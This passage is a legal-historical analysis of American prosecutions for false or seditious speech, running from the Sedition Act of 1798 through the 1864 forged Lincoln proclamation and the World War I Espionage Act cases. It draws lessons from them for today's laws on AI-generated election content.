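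Benjamin Fairbanks, a prominent local man who had helped raise the same pole, also pleaded guilty. He said he had not known "how heinous an offense it was", and a friend told the court that Brown had influenced him. The court sentenced him to a $5 fine and six hours in jail. It had some reason to treat Brown more harshly, since Brown had been the leader and had made many speeches, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole difference.

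The best-known sentences do not support Bird's claim that many sentences under section 2 reached or approached the maximum of two years and $2,000. Brown's prison term came nearest to the limit, while Lyon, Cooper and Callender each received nine months or less. Arrest, bail and legal costs made the law more damaging than those sentences suggest, especially for a printer with one press and no one else to run it.

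### How Pickering chose his cases

Prosecutions came in bursts, the first following the Act's passage in the summer of 1798. After a lull, prosecutors began a new series of newspaper cases in mid-1799, as time ran short to try defendants before the presidential election of 1800. The federal circuit courts that tried these cases usually sat only twice a year in each state, so a printer indicted in the autumn might not face a jury until spring.

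Pickering's letters show him organising this second effort. On 1 August 1799 he wrote to President Adams about Thomas Cooper. On 12 August he wrote to the federal prosecutors in Maryland and New York, and on 14 August to the one in Virginia, Thomas Nelson. He ordered Nelson to read the *Richmond Examiner*, for which Callender wrote, and look for anything he could prosecute. Pickering had chosen the newspaper before identifying a particular lie in it, the reverse of how a prosecutor would ordinarily proceed.

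Cooper's case suggests another motive, retaliation for a later publication. He published his handbill in November 1799 but was not arrested for it until April 1800. In between, the Senate summoned Duane to answer for an article, and Duane asked Cooper to represent him. Cooper refused in a public letter, saying he would not appear before the Senate "with their gag in my mouth". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Thomas Cooper & Elizabeth Ryland Priestley, Guest-Blogging* argues that this letter probably prompted his prosecution for the handbill.

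The timing has partly innocent explanations. Critics write more about a president when he is running for re-election, so even an honest prosecutor would have had more to prosecute in 1799 and 1800. The Fries trials also occupied William Rawle, the federal prosecutor in Philadelphia, for much of the spring of 1799. But neither explains Pickering's instructions to search a newspaper for offences.

### How marshals picked juries

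Under the Judiciary Act of 1789, federal courts chose jurors by lot or by whatever other method the state used. The court clerk issued the call for jurors, and the marshal, a presidential appointee, carried it out. Lyon and Callender complained that marshals had deliberately picked Federalists. Callender's complaint is easy to believe because he was tried in Virginia, where an impartial selection should have produced many Republicans.

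In Congress, Edward Livingston had predicted that critics of the government would be more likely to "receive an impartial trial" in a state court, according to *The Invention of First Amendment Federalism*. In 1800 Senator Charles Pinckney, a South Carolina Republican, proposed as a remedy that every federal jury be drawn by lot from a list of all qualified jurors in the district. The Senate postponed his bill. Congress instead passed a law requiring federal courts that followed state practice to copy the procedures of the state's highest court, so marshals could still choose jurors wherever the state let its own officers choose them.

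Grand juries did not always indict when Federalists wanted them to. In November 1798 Alexander Addison, the Pennsylvania judge who had defended the Act in his own charges, told Pickering that two grand juries had refused to indict over the *Herald of Liberty*, a Republican paper in the west of the state. In Delaware in 1800, after a grand jury had found no crimes, Justice Samuel Chase told it about a "seditious printer" in Wilmington and had the district attorney search the man's newspapers. The search produced no indictment, and the House later made the episode one of its charges against Chase. Jurors could protect a printer only if the officials who summoned them had left enough independent people on the panel.

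### Hamilton's pamphlet

In October 1800 Alexander Hamilton, the former treasury secretary and the most powerful Federalist outside the government, wrote a pamphlet of more than fifty pages on John Adams's conduct and character. He accused the president of "disgusting egotism" and "distempered jealousy", and said that "great and intrinsic defects" made him unfit for office. Hamilton wanted Federalist electors to support the party's other candidate equally, which might have made that candidate president. He meant the pamphlet for a limited circle of Federalists, but Republicans obtained a copy and newspapers printed extracts.

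Hamilton's pamphlet is the best available test of whether the government enforced the Act even-handedly. There were grounds to prosecute him under the standards of intent that Justices Paterson and Chase had applied to Lyon and Cooper. His language was harsher than most of Cooper's, and he too hoped to change how people voted. He would also have struggled to prove his charge of "distempered jealousy" to a jury.

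Cooper, who had just left prison, tried to have Hamilton prosecuted. The government brought no charge.

The government may have had other reasons for not prosecuting Hamilton. Adams had dismissed Pickering in May, and the new secretary of state, John Marshall, had said in 1798 that he would have opposed the Act. A case begun in late October could hardly have reached trial before Adams left office. Hamilton had also served with Adams's ministers and might have been able to prove some of his factual claims. One decision not to prosecute cannot establish a policy of favouritism. But the Act supposedly protected the presidency from public contempt, and Hamilton had attacked a sitting president weeks before the electors voted. His opinion also carried far more weight than David Brown's.

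### Whether Republicans simply printed more lies

A defender of the Federalists could accept all these figures and still deny that the government was biased, because opposition papers are the ones that attack a government. Suppose a state made it a crime to publish malicious falsehoods about its governor. Even a fair prosecutor would charge mostly the governor's opponents, because supporters have little reason to publish such falsehoods. Similarly, if Republicans told most of the lies about Adams, we would expect them to make up most of the defendants.

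Prosecutors had plenty of abuse to choose from. Bache's paper, for example, called Adams "blind, bald, crippled and toothless". No one seems to have measured how many false statements each party's papers made about federal officials, so the argument cannot be tested directly.

It explains why a fair prosecutor would have charged more Republicans than Federalists, but not why the government charged so many people who had made no false statement of fact. Peck had circulated a petition, Baldwin had made a joke, and Llewellyn's sign expressed an opinion about the Constitution. The same explanation also does not account for Pickering's choosing newspapers to target before he had chosen falsehoods to prosecute.

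The argument also omits the lies that the Act did not cover. Federalist papers called Republicans "a nest of traitors", but the Act did not protect the vice president, private citizens or individual members of Congress. The law's wording had therefore created much of the imbalance before Pickering wrote any letters.

The Federal Judicial Center describes all the accused as opponents of the Adams administration. Reviewers quoted on the publisher's page for Bird's *Criminal Dissent* (2019) say he also found a few Federalists among the targets. If so, enforcement was less uniform but still fell mostly on the administration's opponents.

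### Jefferson's "selected" prosecutions

After Jefferson became president in 1801, Federalist editors soon attacked him as fiercely as Republicans had attacked Adams. In 1802 he told his attorney general that he wanted to try "getting along without public prosecutions for libels". In a letter of 5 February 1803, printed in *The Correspondence of Thomas Jefferson*, he complained of the newspapers but said it was better "to trust the public judgment, rather than the magistrate" to separate truth from falsehood.

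Two weeks later he wrote to Thomas McKean, the Republican governor of Pennsylvania, in a letter marked "entirely confidential". He suggested that a few prosecutions of "the most prominent offenders" would help restore the integrity of the press. He wanted "a selected" prosecution rather than a general one, "for that would look like persecution", as quoted by Brewminate, a history website. He enclosed a newspaper he thought would make a good example. Pennsylvania later prosecuted the Federalist editor of the *Port Folio*, and a jury acquitted him.

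Jefferson could say that he had always accepted the states' power to punish libel and had denied only that Congress had it. In his second inaugural address, in 1805, he said openly that state laws provided "wholesome punishments" for falsehood and defamation. This distinction between state and federal power answers the charge that he had changed his view of the Constitution, but not the charge of partiality, since he was proposing to select the offenders from among his opponents.

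New York had begun its own case in January 1803, a month before Jefferson wrote to McKean. Harry Croswell, the young Federalist editor of a small paper called *The Wasp*, had printed the charge that Jefferson paid Callender to slander Washington and Adams. Jefferson had given Callender money, but described it as charity. In *People v. Croswell*, Croswell's lawyers asked for time to bring Callender, who had since turned against Jefferson, to testify about the payments. Morgan Lewis, the state's Republican chief justice, refused because truth was no defence under the common law. He also told the jurors that they could decide only whether Croswell had published the words and whether the words meant what the prosecution said. The jury convicted Croswell.

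Croswell had fewer rights in a state court than Callender formally had under the Sedition Act. Livingston had been wrong to trust state courts, at least in the case of a Federalist in New York. Hamilton argued for a new trial in 1804, saying that jurors should hear evidence that the alleged libel was true, although he had himself started a state libel case in 1799 against a man who worked for the *Argus*. The court split two to two, and Croswell was never sentenced. In 1805 the legislature made truth a defence for anyone who published "with good motives and for justifiable ends".

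### The Connecticut cases

In Connecticut, Federalists controlled the state courts and Republicans controlled the federal courts. Early in 1806 the state courts indicted the Republican editor of the *Litchfield Witness* for seditious libel. That September a federal grand jury indicted Barzillai Hudson and George Goodwin, the Federalist editors of the *Connecticut Courant*. According to Mogck's *Connecticut Federalists in President Jefferson's (Republican) Court*, a Republican marshal had packed this grand jury with Republicans. The judge, Pierpont Edwards, was a loyal supporter of President Jefferson, who had appointed him that year.

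Hudson and Goodwin had reprinted an article claiming that Congress had secretly voted two million dollars as "a present to Bonaparte" for permission to make a treaty with Spain. The administration did plan to pay France to help the United States acquire Florida from Spain, so the accusation was a hostile description of a real policy. Cooper's accusation about the standing army had been too.

After the Sedition Act expired, the federal prosecutor relied on the common law, although Republicans had spent years denying that federal courts could punish common-law crimes. Edwards had told an earlier grand jury, as Paterson or Chase could have, that seditious publications were "calculated to create distrust and jealousy, to excite hatred against the government".

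Jefferson later claimed that he knew nothing of the Connecticut prosecutions until they were well advanced, and that he then immediately ordered an end to them. Mogck shows that this was untrue. Gideon Granger, the postmaster general, wrote to Jefferson about the prosecutions in October 1806, soon after the indictments, worried that Republicans were creating precedents for the "dreadful doctrines" of the Federalists. In February 1807 Jefferson told a Connecticut supporter that he had "never expressed a sentiment" on the prosecutions. According to Mogck, Jefferson stepped in only to stop the case against a clergyman, Azel Backus, because a trial might have exposed Jefferson's attempt to seduce a friend's wife many years earlier.

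Mogck suspects that Jefferson encouraged the prosecutions, but he relies partly on a gap in Edwards's papers, which could have many explanations. He concludes more firmly, from dated letters, that Jefferson knew about the cases and let them continue while they suited him. Mogck also discloses that a founder of his law firm was a distant relative of Goodwin.

The Supreme Court decided the case against Hudson and Goodwin in 1812. Justice William Johnson, a Jefferson appointee, wrote that federal courts had no power to try common-law crimes. Congress first had to make an act a crime and fix the punishment. After the ruling, the federal government could not prosecute seditious libel unless Congress passed another statute. The Court did not decide whether the First Amendment protected the editors.

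### Party or office

Both parties prosecuted when they controlled the courts, and both aimed mainly at the other side. The Connecticut cases show this most clearly, since within a single year a Federalist state court charged a Republican editor and a Republican federal court charged two Federalists. Officials were not simply protecting whoever held office, because Hamilton attacked a sitting president and was not prosecuted. Unusual Federalist intolerance doesn't explain the pattern either, because Republican officials also targeted the *Courant*.

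The parties differed in scale. The Federalists passed a national law and ran a campaign of prosecutions from the secretary of state's office in an election season. The Republicans never replaced the Sedition Act, and the Federal Judicial Center describes the state prosecutions of the following years as relatively infrequent and largely ineffective. But Jefferson's letter to McKean shows that the change of party had barely changed the temptation to prosecute. He knew that prosecuting every offender would look like persecution, so he favored prosecuting fewer of them.

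## Prosecutions for false reports in later wars

After the Sedition Act expired, Congress passed no new law against publishing falsehoods about the government for more than a century. During the Civil War, the army closed two New York newspapers in 1864 for publishing a forged proclamation. In 1917, during the First World War, Congress made it a crime to spread false statements intended to harm the war effort.

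### The forged proclamation of 1864

On the morning of 18 May 1864, during the Civil War, the *New York World* and the *Journal of Commerce* printed a forged proclamation in President Lincoln's name that called for 400,000 more soldiers. It set a day of "fasting, humiliation, and prayer", described the Union's recent failures and threatened an immediate draft in any state that missed its quota. Violent riots against the draft had broken out in New York less than a year earlier. Stocks fell, the price of gold rose, and angry crowds gathered outside the stock exchange.

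Joseph Howard, city editor of the *Brooklyn Eagle*, had forged the text in Lincoln's name. He had lost heavily in stocks and gold and wanted his money back. According to HistoryNet, he showed a draft to a broker, who agreed that such news would raise the price of gold, and Howard then bought a large quantity. On the night of 17 May he dictated the text to a young reporter, Francis Mallison, who wrote out copies in the style of the Associated Press news agency, on paper stolen from the agency. A boy posing as the agency's messenger delivered the copies to the main New York dailies between three and four in the morning, when most editors had gone home and night foremen were in charge.

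In *Major-General John A. Dix to Edwin M. Stanton, May 18, 1864*, the general commanding in New York wrote to the secretary of war that the forged proclamation matched Associated Press dispatches in paper and handwriting and was "admirably calculated to deceive". But the night editor of *The New York Times*, who was still at work, did not recognise the handwriting and asked the Associated Press, which replied that the proclamation was "false as hell". The *Herald* printed it but stopped the edition before it left the building. The Associated Press issued a public denial at 11 a.m., and the *World* stopped sales and offered a reward for information about the forger.

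Lincoln's government assumed that the two newspapers had committed treason. In his order to Dix, printed in *Series III Volume IV* of the official war records, the president wrote that they had "wickedly and traitorously" published the forgery to help the enemy. He told Dix to arrest their editors, owners and publishers, hold them for a military trial and seize their printing works. The order also covered anyone who republished the proclamation to aid the enemy after public notice that it was false. That part was much fairer because it required both knowledge and a bad purpose, neither of which the editors of the *World* and the *Journal of Commerce* had shown.

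Dix told Stanton that the newspapers looked like victims of a hoax, but Stanton insisted on the order, and soldiers closed both papers that day. Stanton also suspected the Independent Telegraph Company, a rival of the Associated Press, of knowingly transmitting the fake. Soldiers ransacked its Washington office and took everyone there to prison, although the proclamation had never passed over a telegraph wire. HistoryNet reports that Lincoln withdrew the order to arrest the two chief editors, but Civil War Months' *The Gold Hoax* (2024) reports that the editors spent three days in prison.

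The broker who had seen Howard's draft gave him away. Howard was arrested on 20 May and confessed to what he called "a stock-jobbing operation". According to Dix, Howard cleared the telegraph company and everyone in the press except Mallison. Lincoln let the newspapers reopen but did not exonerate the men who ran them. Stanton passed on the president's view that "a plea of ignorance or want of criminal intent" did not excuse them.

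Howard spent three months without trial in Fort Lafayette, a military prison in New York Harbor. Lincoln released him in August after an appeal from Henry Ward Beecher, a famous antislavery preacher whose support Lincoln needed in an election year. He released Mallison a month later. *The New York Times* rehired Howard immediately. It had condemned the closures, comparing them to "hanging a man in advance of the trial". The governor of New York told the district attorney to take legal action against Dix, and motions of censure narrowly failed in both houses of Congress.

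Howard's forgery is the closest old parallel to a deepfake. He counterfeited Lincoln's own words and copied the marks by which a newspaper recognised a genuine dispatch, rather than criticising the president or misreporting something he had done. One message to the Associated Press was enough to expose him, and nobody had to settle a political argument first. The markets moved before the denial appeared, so the episode also gives defenders of AI content laws the example of rapid harm that the Federalists lacked.

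Howard's forged proclamation was nearly true, however. Lincoln wrote in a note, quoted in Lincoln Memorial Shrine's *The Gold Hoax*, that he had signed "a very modest paper" the night before about drafting 300,000 men. The public's reaction to the fake led him to delay the real call until July. Howard's lucky guess about the president's plans does not seem to excuse the forgery.

Few people would have objected if a court had tried Howard for fraud. The government's mistake was to punish the people he had fooled. Both newspapers were fiercely hostile to Lincoln, which made it easy for his cabinet members to believe that the papers had joined a plot. On paper, California's AB 2839 would have avoided this mistake because it applied only to distributors who acted knowingly and with malice. Montana's "knew or should have known" standard is riskier because a prosecutor could argue that the foreman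 at the *World* should have known the report was false, since the night editor of the *Times* had asked about it.

### The false-statements clause of 1917

Congress declared war on Germany in April 1917 and passed the Espionage Act in June. German agents had already been active in the United States before then. Baker's *The Abuse of Civil Liberties in World War I* describes espionage operations against bridges, transport and munitions works, and the explosion that destroyed a munitions depot in New York Harbor. President Woodrow Wilson also wanted the power to censor the press, but newspapers fought the proposal and the House removed it from the bill.

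Section 3 of the Espionage Act of 1917 created three offences that applied only in wartime. The first was to "willfully make or convey false reports or false statements" to hamper the armed forces or help the enemy. The others were causing disloyalty or refusal of duty in the forces, and obstructing recruitment. The maximum penalty was a $10,000 fine and 20 years in prison, ten times the longest term under section 2 of the Sedition Act of 1798.

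Read literally, the false-statements clause was narrower than the 1798 law. It applied only if the speaker was trying to damage the war effort, so it did not cover a lie that merely made the president look contemptible. The clause had no separate truth defence, but one was hardly necessary because the government had to prove that the statement was false.

In May 1918 Congress added nine more offences in an amendment often called the Sedition Act of 1918. Most of these did not require a false statement. The amendment punished "disloyal, profane, scurrilous, or abusive language" about the form of government, the Constitution, the flag or military uniforms, and language meant to bring them into contempt or disrepute. Some in Congress wanted to exempt people who spoke with good motives and for justifiable ends, the standard New York had adopted after Harry Croswell's trial. The attorney general,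 Thomas Gregory, objected that some of the most dangerous propaganda came from people with good motives, and Congress left the exemption out.

Federal prosecutors brought more than 2,000 cases, mostly under section 3 of the Espionage Act, and won at least 1,055 convictions, according to *Espionage Act (1917) and Sedition Act (1918)*, an encyclopaedia article. None of the convictions was for spying or sabotage. Roughly thirty people had been charged over words under the 1798 Act, so the number of cases was more than sixty times as high, while the population had grown about twentyfold. These totals do not separate the false-statement cases from the rest.

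The trial of Rose Pastor Stokes, a socialist, shows that a jury could treat a political opinion as a false statement of fact. She had written to a newspaper: "I am for the people, and the government is for the profiteers." The jury found that this was false and that she knew it, and the judge sentenced her to ten years in prison. An appeal court overturned the conviction in March 1920, long after the war had ended.

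### *Schaefer v. United States*

The Supreme Court considered the false-statements clause in two cases in early 1920. The first concerned the *Philadelphia Tageblatt*, a German-language daily. It could not afford a telegraph service, so it took its news from other papers, cutting items to fit and translating them where necessary. It told readers that the American people had not wanted the war, and under the headline "Yankee Bluff" it reprinted a Berlin paper's article mocking American preparations. A jury convicted five of its officers.

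To prove that the paper's news was false, the prosecutors compared its items with the versions it had copied. They treated any difference as falsification and did not try to show that what the *Tageblatt* had printed was untrue. Justice Louis Brandeis went through three examples in his dissent:

- To a report about bread rationing in the Netherlands, the paper had supposedly added a sentence saying that the Dutch would let American grain rot before accepting America's terms. In the German original this sentence stood outside the quotation marks, after a dash, as the editor's comment. The translation in the indictment had moved it inside.
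- From a report on the German capture of Riga, the paper had left out a sentence concluding that the defeat had united Russia's political factions.
- In a report of a speech by Senator Robert La Follette on taxing war profits, the paper had him predicting "bread riots" where he had spoken of "bread lines".

The trial judge told the jurors that they could use their general knowledge in deciding whether the publications were false. Justice Joseph McKenna, writing for six of the nine justices, approved this instruction. He thought that the alterations had given the dispatches a meaning that weakened enthusiasm for the war, and that the government did not have to show any effect on readers. "The tendency of the articles and their efficacy were enough for offense", he wrote, applying the old harmful-tendency test. McKenna also called an article "willfully false" because it claimed that the people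 had not demanded the war, although a court could hardly verify such a claim.

The Court threw out the convictions of the paper's president and treasurer, who had nothing to do with what it printed. The Court upheld five-year sentences for the two editors and a two-year sentence for Herman Lemke, the business manager. Justice John Clarke, who dissented separately, described Lemke as a bookkeeper with no say over the contents.

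The La Follette item gave the government its best argument. The paper had reported him as predicting riots when he had predicted bread lines, and McKenna reasoned that the change suggested resistance rather than hardship. A law against faked recordings could similarly cover audio of a speech in which someone had altered one word. But the article later quoted La Follette at length and used "bread lines" correctly, so a reader who finished it would have learned what he meant. McKenna answered that the change matched the hostile tone of the paper's other articles. He was therefore using the editors' opinions to decide how serious a mistranslation was.

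Clarke found it even harder to see the omissions as crimes. One report on the political crisis in Russia had left out a proposal by the writer Maxim Gorky for a separate war against Germany. Nobody claimed that the rest of the report was harmful. On the government's theory, the editors' offence was failing to print something that might have discouraged the Germans. Brandeis, joined by Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, thought the jury had convicted the editors for "a disloyal heart". He would have limited the clause to wilful untruths that could mislead the public or officials on matters such as military operations, food supplies or the government's finances.

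### *Pierce v. United States*

The second case began in Albany, New York, where the local Socialist Party had received copies of a pamphlet called *The Price We Pay*. Irwin St. John Tucker, an Episcopal clergyman, had written it to attack the war in lurid terms and recruit people to socialism. Prosecutors in Baltimore had already charged other people over the pamphlet, so the Albany members voted to wait before distributing it. When the Baltimore judge directed an acquittal, they asked for volunteers. Three men started at about half past five one Sunday morning in July 1917 and left copies on doorsteps across the city. They went out again on later Sundays, and a fourth man joined them. Police arrested all four on 26 August.

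The indictment alleged that five sentences were false. Three warned that recruiting officers would come for people's sons and then for older and younger men. An army major testified that recruiting concerned only volunteers, not the draft, but the Supreme Court had since held that the word covered both. Congress had also extended the draft to more age groups, as the pamphlet predicted. The fourth claimed that the attorney general was so busy jailing people who sat through the national anthem that he could not protect the food supply. A federal prosecutor testified that sitting through the anthem was not a federal crime.

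The fifth sentence, which mattered most, claimed that America had entered the war because the banker J. P. Morgan's loans to the Allies would go unpaid if Germany won. To rebut this, the government offered President Wilson's speech asking Congress to declare war.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions by seven votes to two. Justice Mahlon Pitney wrote that "common knowledge" was enough to show that the claims about the causes of the war were "grossly false". He said it also helped prove that the four men knew this. The defence said that nobody should take the pamphlet literally. Pitney replied that the men had given it to readers of every kind, and some would take it literally.

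Brandeis, again joined by Holmes, wrote that the government should have had to show that the statement could be proved false, that it was false, and that the defendant knew it was false. He argued that the sentence about Morgan could not be proved false, because wars have many causes and historians rarely agree on which was decisive. Members of Congress had made much the same claim about the loans when they debated the declaration of war. Brandeis read the line about the anthem as an exaggerated way of saying that the Justice Department had the wrong priorities.

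Brandeis had the stronger argument. Thomas Cooper was convicted in 1800 partly because Justice Chase, rather than the jury, decided whether the country was at peace. In Albany the government used one side's explanation of a war to prove that the other side's was a lie. The burden of proof had moved from the accused to the prosecution since Cooper's trial, but that did little to help the four socialists when jurors could find statements false based on what everyone supposedly knew.

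Pitney's standard for the defendants' state of mind should also have protected them. He wrote that the jury could convict if the defendants knew the statements were false or had distributed them recklessly, without trying to find out. The Supreme Court used a similar formula in 1964 to protect people who criticise officials. Pitney's standard could not protect anyone in Albany, because the Court had already treated a disputed opinion as a false fact. A legislature that requires knowledge or recklessness in an AI content law still has to define carefully what the speaker must have known to be false.

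### Holmes on the nation's repentance

A few months before these rulings, the Court had upheld 20-year sentences for people who distributed leaflets against American intervention in Russia. Holmes dissented in *Abrams v. United States* (1919), writing that the defendants had as much right to publish the leaflets as the government had to publish the Constitution. When the government argued that the First Amendment left the old law of seditious libel in force, Holmes replied that he had thought the United States had shown its repentance for the Sedition Act of 1798 by repaying the fines imposed under it.

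Only Brandeis joined Holmes's dissent in Abrams v. United States. Holmes was right that the government had repaid fines imposed under the Sedition Act of 1798, which he took as a sign of repentance. But in 1918 Congress had again banned language meant to bring the government into contempt or disrepute, this time without requiring that it be false.

### Montana's talkers

Congress borrowed much of the 1918 amendment from a Montana law passed a few months earlier. Montana's law set penalties of up to 20 years in prison and a $20,000 fine for "disloyal, profane, violent, scurrilous, contemptuous, slurring, or abusive language" about the government, the Constitution, the military or the flag. The state prosecuted about 150 people, according to Stephens in *When Speech Wasn't Free*. Most of those convicted were first- or second-generation immigrants from Germany or Austria.

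Some of those convicted had been talking in saloons. Ben Kahn, a travelling liquor salesman, called the wartime food regulations "a big joke" and received a sentence of seven and a half to 20 years. Janet Smith, a postmistress, received five to ten years for suggesting that people let their livestock into the crops to avoid helping the government. When Herman Bausch, a pacifist farmer, refused to buy war bonds, a mob came to his house and nearly lynched him. The state then convicted him for what he had said to the mob, and his small son died while he was in prison. Fay Rumsey's family lost their homestead, and his 12 children went to orphanages or other families.

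The law's supporters argued that arrests would keep mobs from dealing with disloyal people themselves. They had reason to fear mobs. In 1917 masked men in Butte had taken Frank Little, an organiser for a radical union, the Industrial Workers of the World (IWW), from his boarding house and hanged him. But in the Bausch case, the state jailed the mob's victim. The law professor Zechariah Chafee, whom Baker quotes, called 20 years in prison "a very queer kind of protection".

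In May 2006 Governor Brian Schweitzer, a descendant of German-speaking immigrants, pardoned 78 people after journalism and law students at the University of Montana researched their cases. "We had it wrong", he said in a speech reported in the Los Angeles Times' *War Critics Pardoned, Nearly 9 Decades Later*. Some sources put the number convicted at 79. Stephens writes that all 78 went to prison, but UPI's *Montana WWI seditionists are pardoned* (2006) gives 41, which fits better with a law that also allowed fines. No one served more than three years, less time than the sentences suggest.

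### Who was accused in 1798 and 1918

The Federalists had mostly prosecuted the other main party and its editors. In the First World War both main parties supported the war, and the government prosecuted people outside them: socialists, IWW organisers, pacifists and German-language newspapers. The best-known defendant was Eugene Debs, the Socialist candidate for president, who was sentenced to ten years for a speech and ran again from prison in 1920. Matthew Lyon had also run from jail, in Vermont, and won his seat in Congress.

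The government also learned of cases differently. Timothy Pickering had read newspapers and written to prosecutors himself. In 1917 and 1918 the Justice Department relied on hundreds of thousands of tips, many of them from the American Protective League, a volunteer group whose members carried badges and looked for spies and "slackers". Baker describes its members searching a family's basement in Berkeley, California, for hoarded food and finding tins and biscuits the household had bought wholesale. Such informers could pursue private grudges as well as political ones. This may be why few of the Montana defendants ran newspapers and many resembled Luther Baldwin, the New Jersey man fined in 1798 for a joke he made while tipsy.

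### Whether war is a special case

A defender of today's election laws can object that all these cases come from wars. A false report about an army can get people killed. 1914-1918-online's *Social Conflict and Control, Protest and Repression (USA)* explains that officials in 1917 feared opponents of the war would sway men of draft age. Holmes himself had written for a unanimous Court in 1919 that a nation at war need not tolerate everything it would allow in peacetime. Charles Amidon, a federal judge in North Dakota, also recalled that wartime jurors looked at him "with the savagery of wild animals". A dispute over an altered photograph in a state primary is unlikely to produce such hostility or a 20-year sentence.

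The strain of wartime is a good reason not to treat the wartime sentences as a forecast, but it does not explain the Supreme Court's reasoning, because the justices decided *Schaefer* and *Pierce* more than a year after the fighting stopped. Justice Clarke complained that even "in this calmer time" his colleagues would not correct mistakes caused by the strain of the war's first months. Congress had repealed the 1918 amendment by March 1921, according to the National Constitution Center's *How the Supreme Court ruled on press censorship cases*, but it left the false-statements clause of 1917 in place. In December 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt pardoned the people who still had convictions under these laws.

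The problem of proof in *Pierce* would arise in peacetime too. If a state made it a crime to publish false statements about why a governor closed a hospital, jurors would again have to choose between rival explanations of a public decision. They would probably be less united than the jurors of 1918, which would help some defendants but also make the verdict depend more on which party's voters were on the jury.

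The wartime convictions are much weaker evidence about a law confined to forged recordings. Apart from La Follette's "bread riots", the disputed passages in *Schaefer* and *Pierce* were comments, omissions and arguments that nobody could have mistaken for forgeries. Howard's proclamation is the better comparison. Officials knew within hours that it was fake and still closed the wrong businesses. But Lincoln's government was acting by military order, without a statute defining the offence or a judge reviewing the order. Howard never stood trial, so his case cannot show how a jury would have treated him, or the editors he fooled, under a law against such forgeries.

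## Repudiation: how voters, Congress and historians judged the Act

No court struck down the Sedition Act. Its bad reputation comes from the protests of state legislatures and Republican writers, Adams's defeat in 1800, and Congress's decision to begin repaying the fines forty years later. These critics had different objections, and many thought a state could punish speech that Congress could not.

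### Kentucky and Virginia

In November 1798 Kentucky's legislature declared the Act "void and of no force" in resolutions that Thomas Jefferson, then vice president, had secretly drafted. *Kentucky Resolutions*, as printed by the American Battlefield Trust, mainly argues that the states had made the Constitution as a contract and had given the federal government only certain powers. On this view, Congress could punish treason, counterfeiting, crimes at sea and offences against the law of nations, "and no other crimes whatever". For the same reason, the resolutions declared void a new law against defrauding the Bank of the United States, so this argument rested on the limits of Congress's power to create crimes rather than on free speech.

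Virginia followed in December with resolutions that James Madison had drafted, also anonymously. They called the Act unconstitutional and said that the states were "duty bound, to interpose", without saying how. They judged it worse than other abuses of power because it attacked the right of "freely examining public characters and measures", on which every other right depended. An address to the people, extracted in the American Battlefield Trust's *Virginia Resolutions and Extracts From The Address To The People*, answered the Federalists' appeals to the French threat. It called the advice to overlook abuses at home until a foreign danger had passed "an artifice which may be forever used", because people in power can always find another danger.

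Wendell Bird's research, as Schafer summarises it, shows that eight states rejected the two sets of resolutions, though historians long wrote that every other state did. Only four of the eight said that the Act was constitutional. Others objected to the idea that a state legislature could judge a federal law. Tennessee told its members of Congress to work for repeal, and Georgia did much the same. North Carolina's lower house called the Act unconstitutional, while South Carolina pleaded lack of time. Kentucky itself backed away from open defiance in its second resolutions, *The Kentucky Resolutions, 1799*, promising to "bow to the laws of the Union" while protesting against them.

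### Madison's argument about elections

Madison had steered the First Amendment through Congress in 1789. In January 1800, as a member of the Virginia legislature, he wrote a long report defending its resolutions. Republicans circulated the report in that year's election campaigns.

Madison's *Report on the Virginia Resolutions* began with the Federalists' claim that a free press meant only freedom from licensing. It "would seem a mockery", he wrote, to forbid laws that stopped people from publishing but allow laws that punished them afterwards. He argued that the English rule suited a country that feared its king and trusted its Parliament, but Americans had limited their legislature as well as their executive. He pointed out that even in Britain, newspapers freely attacked ministers and parliamentary candidates, because those men had to answer for their conduct.

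His most original argument concerned elections. The Constitution makes officials face the voters because officials may fail in their duties. Voters ought to think less of those who do, but can learn of their failures only through open discussion. Yet the Act made it a crime to publish with the aim of lowering the public's opinion of those officials. It would be in force during two elections for the whole House, one for part of the Senate and one for the presidency. In each, it would protect candidates already in the government but not their challengers. The candidates would therefore be unequal, and the voters would not be free, because they could not examine both sides equally.

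Madison also saw that the intent requirement would protect a government more the worse it behaved. Critics would be more eager to expose a government that behaved badly, so their intent would be easier to prove and officials would have more reason to prosecute them.

Madison thought the Act gave critics too little protection, although a Federalist could answer that true criticism was still legal. He argued that proving even simple facts in court was burdensome and difficult, and that no one could prove opinions and inferences at all. Thomas Cooper's trial three months later supported his argument.

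This argument applies to states as well as to Congress, since a state law against bringing the governor into contempt would distort an election for governor in the same way. Most AI content laws avoid the inequality that Madison described because they protect challengers as well as officeholders. Their defenders can also use one of his premises. He wrote that the right to vote depends on knowing "the comparative merits and demerits of the candidates", and a faked video of Governor Ruth Hale confessing to a bribe misleads voters about those merits. Madison thought that some abuse of the press was inseparable from its use, and that it was better to leave "a few of its noxious branches" than to damage the tree by pruning, but he was writing about argument and invective, not forged confessions.

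### George Hay and Tunis Wortman

George Hay, who later defended James Callender in court, went further than Madison in an essay of 1799. Freedom of the press, he wrote, meant "a total exemption from any law making any publication whatever criminal". To test the Federalist reading, he inserted it into the First Amendment, which would then forbid Congress only to abridge the right "to publish facts that are true". In the extracts printed by the Federal Judicial Center, Hay called the result absurd, because officials could prosecute whenever they believed a printer had printed something untrue, and people chosen by the government would decide whether he had. He also argued that if Congress could punish false facts because they did harm, it could punish mistaken opinions too, which may do more harm because they are harder to refute.

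Hay also argued, less convincingly, that no law against "licentiousness" was possible because nobody could say exactly where freedom ended and licentiousness began. But judges and juries draw many difficult legal lines.

Tunis Wortman, a New York lawyer, published a book-length treatise in 1800. Levy (1986), in *Wortman, Tunis*, calls it the era's most systematic case for an absolute freedom to publish, except for personal libels. Wortman believed that ordinary people had enough moral sense to govern themselves and that disagreement helped them find the truth. He thought a prosecution might punish a critic but would not change anyone's mind, and that public prosecutions for libel were therefore "more dangerous to Society than the misrepresentation which they are intended to punish" (quoted in the First Amendment Encyclopedia). He would let an official sue a libeller, provided that the official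 had no advantages over a private citizen. Under Wortman's rule, Governor Hale could sue the maker of the video, but the state could not prosecute him for bringing her government into contempt.

Both men were partisans. Albert Gallatin and other Republican congressmen helped to pay for Wortman's book. In 1803, after Callender had turned against Jefferson, Hay published a second essay, arguing that Virginia could make Callender and others who had libelled private individuals put up money as a guarantee of good behaviour. The First Amendment Encyclopedia describes Hay as consistently distinguishing between discussing public affairs and libelling private people. This may be right, but Hay applied the distinction only after Callender had become his opponent.

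### What happened to the newspapers

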